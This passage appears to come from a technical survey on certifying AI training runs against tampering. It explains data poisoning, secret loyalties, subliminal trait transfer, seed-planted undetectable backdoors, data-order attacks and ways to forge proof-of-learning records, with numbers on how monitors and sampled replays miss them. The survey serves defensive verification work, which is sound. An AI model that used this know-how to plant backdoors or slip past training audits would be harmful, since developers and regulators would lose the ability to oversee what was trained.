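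| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 2 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 2 |

Precision is the share of top-rated conversations that were poisoned. It fell because there was less poison to find, while false alarms stayed at about 2% of the clean conversations. Three random samples of this size would contain about 22 poisoned conversations on average, and the monitor gave only 9 the top rating, so it probably missed more than half. Because these numbers are very small, one hit in three is compatible with a true precision between about 6% and 79%.

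Low precision may be acceptable, because the verifier needs only one clear example. An earlier blog post about the project, also called *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, makes this point about the poisoned conversation that the monitor found in the most diluted mix. In that conversation, the assistant gave practical guidance for political violence. There is no innocent reason to put that in fine-tuning data, so it should be enough to trigger a full investigation. A human reviewer would have had to read only three conversations to find it.

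The same monitor would be less practical if poisoned texts were much rarer. Suppose it still flags 2% of clean texts and 40% of poisoned ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is poisoned, a reviewer will read about 500 flagged conversations for each poisoned one, which a company could manage. If 250 documents among 10 billion are poisoned, the reviewer would have to read about two million flagged documents for each poisoned one.

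A loyalty may need more poison than a simple backdoor, which would help the verifier. With the same training method, a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty took the full file of about 60,000. Lamerton and Roger diluted the poison by adding clean conversations, keeping the number of exposures to poisoned ones at about 48,000, so their experiment does not show that a few hundred conversations could plant a loyalty. However, they did not try to disguise the poisoned conversations, and a real attacker surely would.

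### Traits that pass through meaningless data

An attacker may be able to plant a trait using data that contain nothing suspicious. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that one model can pass a trait to another through apparently unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded every reply that contained anything besides numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

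A model with one weight, w, shows how this can happen. Suppose it writes the number 10w and its enthusiasm for cats is w. It starts at w = 1, so it writes 10 and has an enthusiasm of 1. Someone makes the teacher fonder of cats by raising w to 1.5, which also makes the teacher write 15. A student that starts at w = 1 and learns only to write 15 will also end up at w = 1.5, with the same enthusiasm for cats as the teacher. A different model that also writes 10w, but whose enthusiasm is 2 − w, would become less fond of cats as it learned to write 15.

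According to the first explanations, the effect occurs only if the teacher and student started from the same weights, because it depends on how a model connects numbers with cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that networks with different starting weights are unlikely to connect the same biases with the same changes in output. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers trained two open models, Qwen and OLMo, on each other's numbers and concluded that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer in either direction.

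Later work suggests that shared starting weights help but are not necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that transfer does not require models to share starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent between models derived from the same model, but possible between others if the teacher answers a broad range of questions. A verifier should therefore not assume that data from an unrelated model are harmless.

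The effect may be too fragile to use reliably in an attack. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student model that had acquired a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers under the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% without those instructions. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 9%.

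In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning into an attack that worked regardless of which model produced the data and which model was trained on it. The attack survived all 11 defences they applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example.

Content filters miss such data because they screen examples by their meaning. A list of random numbers has no meaning, and the teacher passes on its trait through small differences in which numbers it chose. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the transfer depends mostly on a few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student removes most of the effect, but finding them requires knowing which teachers to compare. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that an attacker could use subliminal methods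 to evade their monitor entirely.

A training record can reveal a planted trait that isn't visible in the training examples. If the trainer has to record which model wrote each synthetic example and under what instructions, the instruction to love cats will be in the record. The verifier can then reject the whole batch without working out which examples carry the trait. This doesn't help if the teacher's preference came from its own training, because then the teacher also needs a certificate, as does any model that taught it. Draganov and colleagues recommend inspecting the finished model as well as its data. That may be easier for subliminal traits than for other hidden behaviour, because *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* presents a way to identify them from how fine-tuning changed the weights.

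### Keeping the data confidential

Searching for poison requires access to the text, which a trainer may want to keep secret for commercial, legal or privacy reasons. Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer could give the verifier only hashes of the data, and make the data available only on a secure computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The verifier could run a monitor there and take away only a list of suspicious positions. The verifier should keep the monitor secret at least until the trainer has committed to the data, because a trainer with earlier access to it could rewrite the poison until it passed.

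*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public data trust that would collect training data and license it to developers, so the verifier would have the data before the developer did. The trust would plant secret pairs of inputs and answers in its data, a harmless use of data poisoning, and later check whether the finished model had learned them. This could show that a developer had used the trust's data, but not that it had used nothing else. To rule out other data, the trust would have to repeat parts of the recorded training, either itself or through outside verifiers with a legal duty of secrecy. Chan and colleagues concede that there may be no way to plant pairs that developers cannot find but models reliably learn.

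Existing disclosure rules require much less. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to publish a summary of the content they used for training, mainly so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Companies use it to report the approximate amount of data, the names of large public datasets, general descriptions of other sources, and a list of the web domains they took the most content from.

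The summary is even less specific than the lists of addresses that Carlini and colleagues studied, because it names domains instead of pages. It contains no hashes and does not fix the order of the data. A trainer could add 250 poisoned documents from a listed domain, or drop a million clean ones, and the summary would still be accurate. The Commission could turn it into a commitment by also requiring the Merkle root. The root is 32 bytes long and would reveal nothing about the data if the trainer had added secret random strings. A regulator who became suspicious years later could then demand the data that match the root.

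## Fixing the randomness so the trainer cannot choose it

Even with harmless data and code, a trainer can plant a backdoor, because training also uses random numbers, which determine the starting weights, the order of the examples and many smaller choices. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that for some networks a trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering with those numbers alone. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient inspection of the finished model will find it.

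### A backdoor made of random numbers

In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for deciding on loans. The model is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application slightly. The company could then charge rejected applicants to tell them which digits to change.

One construction adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It works with any model, and testing will not reveal it. But honest training would not produce the extra circuitry, so a verifier who repeated the training would notice. Another construction is a bigger problem for certificates, because it leaves the data, the code and the training procedure alone. It applies to random Fourier feature networks, which work as follows:

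1. The program draws many random directions. Each direction g is a list of numbers from a bell curve, as long as the input x, and comes with a random shift b between 0 and 1.
2. For each direction, the program multiplies every number in x by the matching number in g and adds up the products. Mathematicians write this total as ⟨g, x⟩. The program uses it to compute a feature, cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).
3. The program multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. If the sum is positive, the answer is yes. Otherwise it is no.

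Training sets only the weights in step 3. The directions stay as the program first drew them.

The cosine in step 2 changes sign whenever ⟨g, x⟩ grows by 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. A dishonest trainer can exploit this by choosing a secret key k, a list of numbers that are mostly zero, and drawing only directions g for which ⟨g, k⟩ is very close to one of these values. Adding k to any input then reverses the sign of every feature, which reverses the sign of the sum and therefore the answer, whatever the trained weights are.

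For example, if the input is x = (0.2, 0.4), the key is k = (1, 1), and the direction is g = (0.8, −0.3) with a shift of 0.1, then ⟨g, k⟩ is 0.5. Without the key, the feature is cos(2π × 0.14), which is 0.64. With the key, it is cos(2π × 0.64), which is −0.64.

A verifier could search the directions for traces of the key. Measured along the key, the directions fall into thin, evenly spaced layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. Anyone could see the layers in a plot if there were only two dimensions, but with hundreds the verifier would have to know which angle to look from, because the directions look like ordinary random points from other angles.

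Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that telling the two apart is at least as hard as certain lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. These problems involve finding a short step between two grid points when given only long, slanted steps. Nobody has proved that they are hard, but encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem.

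The proof of undetectability holds even if the verifier has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The verifier therefore needs evidence of where the random numbers came from, as well as a training record that lists them.

In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built this backdoor with two ordinary Python libraries (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*). Their main test network had 64 inputs and 1,200 features, and the key changed 10 of the inputs. The network was about as accurate as an honest one (68.8% against 68.4%). At first the key reversed 87% of its answers, while a random fake key reversed 49%, about what chance would produce. When the team reduced the allowed distance between ⟨g, k⟩ and a half-integer from 0.1 to 0.001, the real key reversed at least 99.8% of answers and the fake one still reversed about half.

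None of their six statistical tests could distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because no test searched for the layers themselves. One test looked for directions along which the random numbers spread unusually widely or narrowly, but the layers barely change the spread. Collins and colleagues also do not claim that the lattice problem is hard for keys this small. They did show that planting the backdoor takes no special cryptographic software. They note that its owner might leave traces when using it, since the same change would recur in many otherwise unrelated inputs.

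### Honest models have the same weakness

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks with many layers. Their proof requires three things of the network:

- The first layer is a table of random numbers from a bell curve, which turns n inputs into a smaller number m of sums. Training never changes this layer.
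- In the remaining layers, a small change cannot become very large and a large change cannot almost vanish.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness of a pixel.

The key z is a list of n signs, each +1 or −1, which the trainer picks at random. The trainer then draws the random table so that all m sums are almost zero when the input is z. Adding z to any other input barely changes the sums, so the model's output barely changes either. For instance, a system that compares outputs to detect altered images would miss this alteration.

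The total variation distance between the backdoored and honest models is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest possible difference between how often a test flags backdoored models and how often it flags honest ones, however much computing power the test uses. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the distance is roughly 0.1, so a test that flags 5% of honest models would flag at most about 15% of backdoored ones. The 2022 result, by contrast, holds only against inspectors with limited computing power.

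Bogdanov and colleagues measure the strength of a backdoor by how much closer the owner can bring two outputs than an efficient outsider can. The strength grows in proportion to 2^(n/m) / √(nm), reduced by any distortion in the later layers. With the same n and m, this is about 10²⁷.

The exponent comes from counting lists of signs. For any one list, the chance that all m sums of an honest random table shrink to a small fraction κ of their usual size is about κ^m. There are 2^n lists, so at least one of them probably shrinks the sums this much if κ is at least about 2^(−n/m). An honest model therefore has such keys too. Finding one is hard because the best known efficient method only gets κ down to about √(m/n). In the example, that is 0.1 instead of 2^(−100).

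If the trainer cannot choose the random numbers, these colliding inputs still exist, but the trainer is no better at finding them than anyone else. A certificate can therefore show that the trainer has no secret advantage, but not that the model is free of the weakness. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest an innocent use for the key, which is to prove who trained the model. A verifier would have to reject such a model anyway, because the same key gives access to the backdoor.

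The same paper reports small experiments. In a network trained on pictures of clothing, adding an enlarged key to a picture of an ankle boot changed the output much less than replacing it with a picture of another boot did. In single layers with 100 inputs, the planted key shrank the sums hundreds of millions of times further than the best of three search algorithms could. The proof does not cover keys that strong, and an inspector with unlimited computing power could detect them.

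Neither proof applies to an ordinary language model, because the 2022 proof covers a network in which only the last layer is trained and the 2026 proof covers one in which the first layer is never trained. Nobody has proved that structure planted in the starting weights survives when training changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved survival only for the signature backdoor. The 2022 key may also be of little use, since Bogdanov and colleagues note that people without it can efficiently find input changes that work better. Work from 2024 extended undetectable backdoors to some language models, but only to artificial designs in which even the models without a backdoor contain scrambled circuits. The danger to today's large models is therefore unproved, but preventing the trainer from choosing the seed takes very little effort, so a verifier has no good reason to leave that choice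 to the trainer.

### Attacks through the order of the data

A better-tested attack manipulates the order of the training examples. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can damage a model by reordering clean data, without adding or changing any examples.

The one-weight model from earlier shows why order matters. Suppose it starts at w = 1 with a step size of 0.05. Its data are ten copies of the example x = 2, y = 6, which pulls w towards 3, and ten copies of x = 2, y = 2, which pulls w towards 1. If the model reads the copies with y = 6 last, w ends at 2.99. If it reads them first, w ends at 1.01. Both runs use the same data and code, and a verifier who repeats either run in its recorded order will get the recorded result.

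*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026), a study of random-number generators in machine learning, lists earlier attacks in which reordering the training data slowed training, undid its progress, made models less fair to particular groups or planted backdoors. Other attacks use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. By choosing which parts to switch off, an attacker can keep the model from learning certain classes properly.

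Prabhu and colleagues also found that popular software handles seeds differently. Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default, its TensorFlow version draws a number between 1 and a billion, and JAX requires the user to supply one. PyTorch uses different generators on ordinary processors and graphics chips, so the same seed can produce different numbers on different hardware. A training record therefore has to specify both the generator and the seed.

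The certificate should also rule out setting the generator's internal state by hand. PyTorch's CPU generator, the Mersenne Twister, stores 624 numbers of 32 bits each. A trainer who writes those numbers directly can choose the first 624 outputs almost at will. The certificate should accept only a short seed, which a public program expands into all the random numbers using a cryptographic function.

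### Who should draw the seed

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the randomness. This is simple, but the verifier should supply a short seed rather than the random numbers themselves, which it could choose so as to plant a backdoor of its own. Even then, the trainer has to trust that the verifier did not try many seeds and pick a convenient one.

If neither party trusts the other, they can toss a coin together:

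1. The trainer picks a long random number and publishes its hash.
2. The verifier picks its own random number and sends it to the trainer.
3. The trainer reveals its number, and the verifier checks it against the hash.
4. Both combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. If the trainer's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the seed is 1101.

The result is random if at least one of them chose honestly. More parties can join in the same way, and one honest participant is still enough. Step 3 is the weak point because the trainer learns the seed before revealing its number. If it dislikes the result, it can claim that its computer crashed and ask to start again. The verifier should keep a public list of such failures and count each one as an attempt.

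A public beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers on a fixed schedule, removes the need for a conversation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run one that publishes 512 random bits every minute. The trainer commits to everything else in the morning and uses the number the beacon publishes at noon. Anyone can check this years later if they trust the beacon's operator or combine several beacons.

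The trainer could also prove that it drew its random numbers honestly, without revealing them. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, did this for a training method that adds random noise to protect the privacy of people in the data. The trainer and the verifier generate each piece of noise together, and the verifier gets a commitment to the noise without learning its value. Each draw took 0.07 to 0.94 milliseconds on a laptop, depending on the amount of noise.

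Bell and colleagues tested only a simple kind of model, and their method would need a lot of time and bandwidth for a large one. Each draw takes 0.15 milliseconds and about 10 megabits of messages, so generating the starting weights of a model with 7 billion parameters would take 12 days and nearly 9 million gigabytes of traffic. A 32-byte seed can replace these draws unless the random numbers have to stay secret from the verifier.

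Choi and colleagues avoid the need for a second party by computing the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins values end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. Public generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the trainer changes one letter in one document, both change completely. This stops the trainer from making up data to suit particular starting weights, because it doesn't know the starting weights until it has fixed the data.

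The formula cannot cover data that reinforcement learning produces during training. It also lets the trainer choose r, which Choi and colleagues included so that trainers could run several experiments on the same data.

### What a trainer can gain by trying again

A 32-bit number has 2³² possible values, so the trainer can try about 4.3 billion seeds. The trainer hashes the documents once and then recomputes only the end of the formula for each new r. A modern graphics card can do billions of these recomputations in seconds.

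Removing r would not solve the problem, because the trainer could edit the data instead. One optional space at the end of a document gives two versions of the dataset and therefore two seeds. Thirty-three such spaces give 8.6 billion versions, twice as many as r allows, and no reader would notice the difference. A dataset of billions of documents has a practically unlimited number of possible versions.

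Retrying lets the trainer select among outcomes that honest randomness could have produced. Its usefulness depends on how rare the desired outcome is. Suppose a dataset has a million documents, and the trainer wants some of them to come last in training, when they may have the most influence. The table compares this case with the backdoor Collins and colleagues built.

| What the trainer wants from the seed | Chance with one seed | Chance with 4.3 billion seeds |
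|---|---|---|
| One chosen document comes last | 1 in a million | Practically certain |
| Two chosen documents come last, in a given order | 1 in a trillion | About 0.4% |
| Ten chosen documents come last, in a given order | 1 in 10⁶⁰ | Less than 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| All 1,200 random directions fit a given secret key | About 1 in 10^3,239 | About 1 in 10^3,229 |

The last row assumes the tighter tolerance of 0.001 on either side of a half-integer. An honestly drawn direction falls within that range with probability about 1 in 500, and all 1,200 directions must do so at once. Even searching through a vast number of keys for each seed would leave the chance of success negligible. A trainer that has to expand a short seed with a public generator therefore cannot plant this backdoor, even if it can choose the seed.

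The trainer can still look for a flaw that honest training occasionally produces, like the one in Agarwal's threshold model. With a real model, the trainer usually has to finish a run to see the result, which makes retrying expensive. If one seed in a hundred produces the flaw, finding it takes about a hundred runs on average. That would cost $1 billion at $10 million a run, but $10,000 at $100 for a small fine-tuning run, which many attackers could afford. How often honest seeds produce importantly different models is a separate empirical question.

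### Commit first, then draw

The trainer should commit to the data before anyone draws the seed. Otherwise it could make up data to suit the starting weights, like the invented example that moved w from 1 to 3 in a single step. A sensible order is:

1. The trainer fixes the documents, the processing and training code, the settings, the random-number generator and the rule for turning the seed into each random choice. It publishes one hash that covers all of them.
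2. The verifier enters this hash in a dated public register and gives the run a number. Runs that the trainer later abandons stay in the register.
3. At a time announced in advance, a beacon or a joint coin toss produces a random value. The seed is the hash of the trainer's commitment, the run number and this value.
4. The program computes the starting weights and the order of the data from the seed. The trainer commits to both before the first training step.
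5. The verifier computes them independently and compares the results. This takes a tiny fraction of the work of training.

The trainer must register each version of the data before the random value exists, so editing a space no longer gives it an unrecorded extra try. It can still register many runs and submit the best, but the verifier can count them. If a flaw appears in one run out of a thousand, a trainer that registered 20 runs has about a 2% chance of getting at least one with the flaw. A trainer that registers thousands of runs should have to explain why it needed them.

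The rule in step 1 has to cover every random choice, because the trainer could misuse any that it leaves out. Prabhu and colleagues list most of the following:

- which examples go into the training data and which the trainer holds back for testing
- how often the program draws from each source, the order of the examples and their division into batches
- the starting weights of every layer, including layers that training never changes and any small add-ons used for fine-tuning
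- random changes to the examples, such as cropping a picture or hiding words in a sentence
- the parts of the network that dropout switches off at each step
- noise that the program adds to inputs or updates, for instance to protect privacy
- random rounding of numbers, and random choices about which part of a large network handles which input
- random searches for good settings, such as the step size
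- the random choices another model makes when it writes synthetic training data

A verifier can check the code for sources of randomness that were missed. Prabhu and colleagues built a tool that scans a software library and finds every function that depends on random numbers, directly or through other functions. The program should derive a separate seed for each purpose by hashing the main seed together with a label such as "dropout". Otherwise, one extra random draw during data processing would shift every later draw. Counter-based generators, which compute each random number directly from the seed and its position, make this easier.

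Restarts also need a rule. When the error jumps during a long run, trainers sometimes go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip some of the data. Each restart lets the trainer try another data order. The rule should fix in advance which batches the program skips after a restart, and the record should include the abandoned training.

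## Checking a recorded run by repeating parts of it

A verifier could repeat an entire recorded training run to make sure it was genuine. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this for every model would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Schemes that need less computing power repeat only parts of the run, and most of them depend on the trainer not knowing in advance which parts will be repeated.

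### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the procedure on which most of these schemes build. They wanted to settle disputes over stolen models and to check the work of outside computers hired for part of a training run. The procedure has five steps:

1. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps. It also records the settings, the examples in each batch and a hash of each batch.
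2. The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. They must either pass a statistical test for random numbers or come with a proof of their own.
4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the segments with the largest movements.
5. For each chosen segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, repeats the k steps on the recorded batches, and measures how far the result is from the second checkpoint. If every distance is below a set tolerance, the verifier accepts the record.

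The tolerance is necessary because chips round numbers differently and add them in different orders, and these small errors grow. Jia and colleagues repeated a 78,000-step run of a small image model with the same starting weights and the same batches. The final weights of the two runs were 96% as far apart as those of unrelated runs. When they repeated single steps, restarting each time from the recorded weights, the largest error was about 0.1% of that distance. A verifier can therefore compare short segments, but learns little from comparing the final weights of two long runs.

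Jia and colleagues chose the largest movements because genuine updates tend to be small, while a forged record is likely to contain a big jump somewhere. They also argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training. A forger working backwards from the final weights has to compute at least one slope per step, as training does, and is unlikely to arrive at starting weights that look random.

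### How researchers forged records

A forger working backwards can also invent the training data. Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a trainer can generate a different dataset that leads to the same result, as the invented examples did for the one-weight model. Batch hashes prevent this only if the trainer published them before training.

Zhang and colleagues showed in the same year that forging can take much less computation than training. They added small disturbances to the training examples so that each update led towards the weights they wanted to claim. They also found that the statistical test for random starting weights is loose enough for a forger to choose convenient starting weights and still pass.

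Also in 2022, Fang and colleagues examined the tolerance. A verifier has to allow some error, but nobody has an exact theory of how chip noise affects training, so nobody can prove that a given tolerance accepts genuine records and rejects false ones. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, and a forger claims that the weight w moved from 1 to 3 in 400 equal segments with a step size of almost zero. Each recorded segment changes w by 0.005. When the verifier repeats a segment, w barely moves, so it ends about 0.005 from the recorded value, which is within the tolerance. All 400 segments therefore pass, although no training took place.

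The verifier can prevent this by dividing the error by the distance that the weights moved. In the example, the error is as large as the whole recorded movement, so the segment fails. Checking the segments with the largest movements is also a weakness, because a forger can run the training for those segments honestly and invent the rest. It is safer to choose segments at random after the trainer has committed to the record.

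Even so, a tolerance leaves room for manipulation. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much by simulating a trainer who pushes a model towards chosen wrong answers as far as the tolerance allows. The targets were the 100 examples in each test on which the model's correct answer was least secure, so they were easy to flip. The table gives the share of them that flipped under a distance test of the kind used in proof-of-learning.

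| Steps between checkpoints | BERT-large (text) | Qwen3-4B (text) | ResNet-152 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Even in an honest run, more noise builds up over longer segments, so the verifier has to set a wider tolerance, which an attacker can use. Frequent checkpoints reduce the problem but take up a lot of storage. The verifier would not need a tolerance if the repeated steps gave exactly the same numbers as the originals.

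### Testing what the model has memorised

Choi and colleagues counter these attacks partly by deriving the seed from the dataset, as described earlier, which deals with invented starting weights and data. They also check for invented checkpoints with a test that takes little enough compute to apply to every segment.

The test relies on a language model predicting text slightly better just after training on it. The model's prediction error is called the loss, and a passage's memorization score is the average loss on text held back from training minus the loss on the passage. If the loss is 3.20 on held-back text and 3.12 on the passage, the score is 0.08. The score jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the passage, then gradually declines as the model forgets. If a checkpoint came from training on the listed data, the scores for those data should show this jump.

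Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Computing the scores for 1% of the data in each segment was enough to see the pattern. They estimate that their new tests take 1.3% as much compute as training, not counting the compute needed to repeat any suspicious segments.

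The test exposed several kinds of false record:

- Joined runs. A trainer reports the beginning of one run and the end of another, which hides whatever the second model learned before the join. The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no lingering memory of the earlier data.
- Interpolated checkpoints. To avoid that jump, the trainer fills the gap with weighted averages of two real checkpoints. A forger can choose the averages so that the loss on held-back text looks normal, but the averages show no fresh memory of the data listed for them.
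- Omitted data. The trainer lists examples that the model never read, and these behave like held-back text.

The test also gives an upper limit on how much of the listed data is missing. The verifier measures how much each passage's score rose during the segment and finds the cutoff that 10% of held-back passages fall below. Missing passages should fall below it at about the same rate, so if 5% of the listed passages do, at most about half of the listed passages can be missing. In the GPT-2 experiments, this limit distinguished complete segments from ones with as little as 5% of the data removed. A high limit doesn't prove that anything is missing, so the verifier has to repeat the segment to confirm it.

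Secret additions are harder to find, because the verifier cannot score text it doesn't have. Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text, or 5% computer code, to a single segment. The memorization test did not detect the additions, but the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and repeating the segment revealed the mismatch. A trainer could hide the unusual movement by leaving out an equal amount of listed data, though the test for omissions might then expose the swap.

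Choi and colleagues say their method does not catch small additions to the training data, including backdoors, or small edits to the weights. A trainer might also mask a large change by secretly using a smaller step size than the record states. Memorization was clearer in larger models but weakened towards the end of training, when trainers usually reduce the step size. This is unfortunate because late examples may have the most influence on the finished model.

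The memorization test did no better in the experiment by Su and colleagues. When their version of the test was the only check, the attacker flipped 86% of the targets in Qwen3-4B, the same share as with no check. The attacker still trained on all the listed data, so the model's memorization of that data looked normal.

### What a random sample misses

To catch small additions, the verifier has to repeat the steps in which they occurred. If it checks a randomly chosen share p of all steps, and b steps are bad, it misses all the bad ones with probability about (1 − p)^b, assuming every check is perfect.

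| Share of steps checked | 1 bad step | 10 bad steps | 100 bad steps | 300 bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Sampling works well against a trainer who cheats throughout the run, for example by skipping a tenth of the work, but badly against one who needs to cheat only once. Detection is even less likely if the verifier repeats whole segments. All 300 bad steps would fit into one of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 run, and a verifier who repeated one segment at random would miss them 94% of the time.

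A single corrupted training step may be enough to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one at every model size they tested. If each document is 1,000 tokens long, they total 250,000 tokens, which is about half of one batch in the GPT-2 run and would be a smaller share of the larger batches often used for larger models. But they mixed the documents into the rest of the data, so their result does not show that a model would learn the backdoor from a single batch, or still have it after thousands of clean ones.

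Some evidence from fine-tuning suggests that a single batch can substantially change a model's behavior. In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that use one-step updates on batches of 16,384 tokens. When a tenth of the batch was poisoned, a Llama model with a billion parameters refused 56% of harmless requests containing the trigger and 8% of those without it, though the results varied widely between runs. With a quarter of the batch poisoned, the refusal rate for harmless requests containing the trigger rose to 88%. An attacker could make such an update at the very end of training, so that no clean batches follow.

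To have a 95% chance of catching a single bad step, the verifier must repeat 95% of the run. Repeating that much is affordable for a short fine-tuning run, and several verifiers can share the work because each segment starts from its own checkpoint. For the largest models, it would nearly double the cost of training.

### Checking part of every step

In Proof-of-Training-Steps, a scheme by Seddik and colleagues, the verifier checks each step as soon as the trainer finishes it, rather than checking a sample of steps. The verifier recomputes the update only for the model's last layers, including the output layer, which produces the probabilities for the next token. It still has to run the whole model on the batch, but it avoids most of the work of computing slopes for the earlier layers. In the best case, the check was three times as fast as the training step.

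The last layers were sensitive to poisoned data. In three of the four models, checking the output layer alone was enough to detect a batch that was about 10% poisoned. In the Llama model, this worked only when about 50% or more of the batch was poisoned, although checking a few more layers helped. The method also caught trainers who secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps.

The verifier would therefore probably notice if half a batch were poisoned, but an attacker can spread the poison over many batches. If 250 documents of 1,000 tokens go into 250 different batches of the GPT-2 run, each makes up 0.2% of its batch, far below the shares that Seddik and colleagues tested. A trainer could also edit the early layers directly, since the verifier never compares those. The experiments covered only fine-tuning of models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on identical hardware. Checking every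 step takes a third as much compute as training, which is still a lot for a large model.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who supply data to a cloud company and pay it to fine-tune a model whose weights they are not allowed to see. AFTUNE divides the run into a grid of blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few training steps. The company commits to the numbers that pass between blocks. The customer later picks blocks to repeat inside a protected area of the company's processors, which the company is not supposed to be able to tamper with.

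This lets the customer concentrate on the blocks that a particular kind of cheating must affect. If the company trains on poisoned data, the first layers receive the wrong input, so the customer can focus on the blocks that contain those layers. In one case from Jin and colleagues, 1,401 poisoned examples affect at least 22 of these input blocks, and checking 10% of the input blocks catches the attack 90% of the time. With 250 poisoned examples, that minimum falls to four blocks and the chance of catching the attack falls to 34%.

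The customer could instead check every input block. In a Llama model with 32 layers and four layers to a block, that is an eighth of the grid. Poisoned input would then be very hard to hide, however few steps it affected. But the company could run the first layers correctly and change only later ones, and to catch that, the customer would have to go back to sampling blocks from the whole grid. Jin and colleagues estimate that a customer who checks 30% of all blocks would catch a change to 20% of the parameters at a single step only about half the time.

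AFTUNE slowed training by 11 to 36% on two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The company also had to store 131 to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples, which would be impractical for pretraining.

### Making the trainer pay for getting caught

OVIG, the system by Su and colleagues, improves the comparison of each repeated segment. The verifier uses the same batch to compute the slopes at the recorded and repeated weights, then compares them number by number. A single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights, so the verifier checks the whole range of differences, from smallest to largest. Honest repeats on ten kinds of graphics chip set the limit for each part of that range.

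OVIG worked far better than the distance test. In the segments that the verifier opened, it detected every attack that Su and colleagues tried, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. Checking 5% of the segments added 14.3% overhead to a run with only about 25 million trainable parameters. OVIG does not cover attacks on the optimizer's state.

The verifier still misses a single bad segment 95% of the time, so Su and colleagues use a deposit to deter cheating. The trainer loses the deposit if any opened segment fails, and in their example about $493 is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

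A deposit works well against a cloud company that might skip work to save money, but is less useful against someone planting a secret loyalty. If success is worth $1 billion to an attacker who needs only one bad segment, the same formula, with the 0.5% false-alarm rate that Su and colleagues assume, gives a required deposit of about $21 billion, and a foreign intelligence service may not care about losing the money.

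### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every step but replay only a few. At each step, their software records a hash of the batch, a fingerprint of the optimizer's state, and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or change an entry without breaking the chain.

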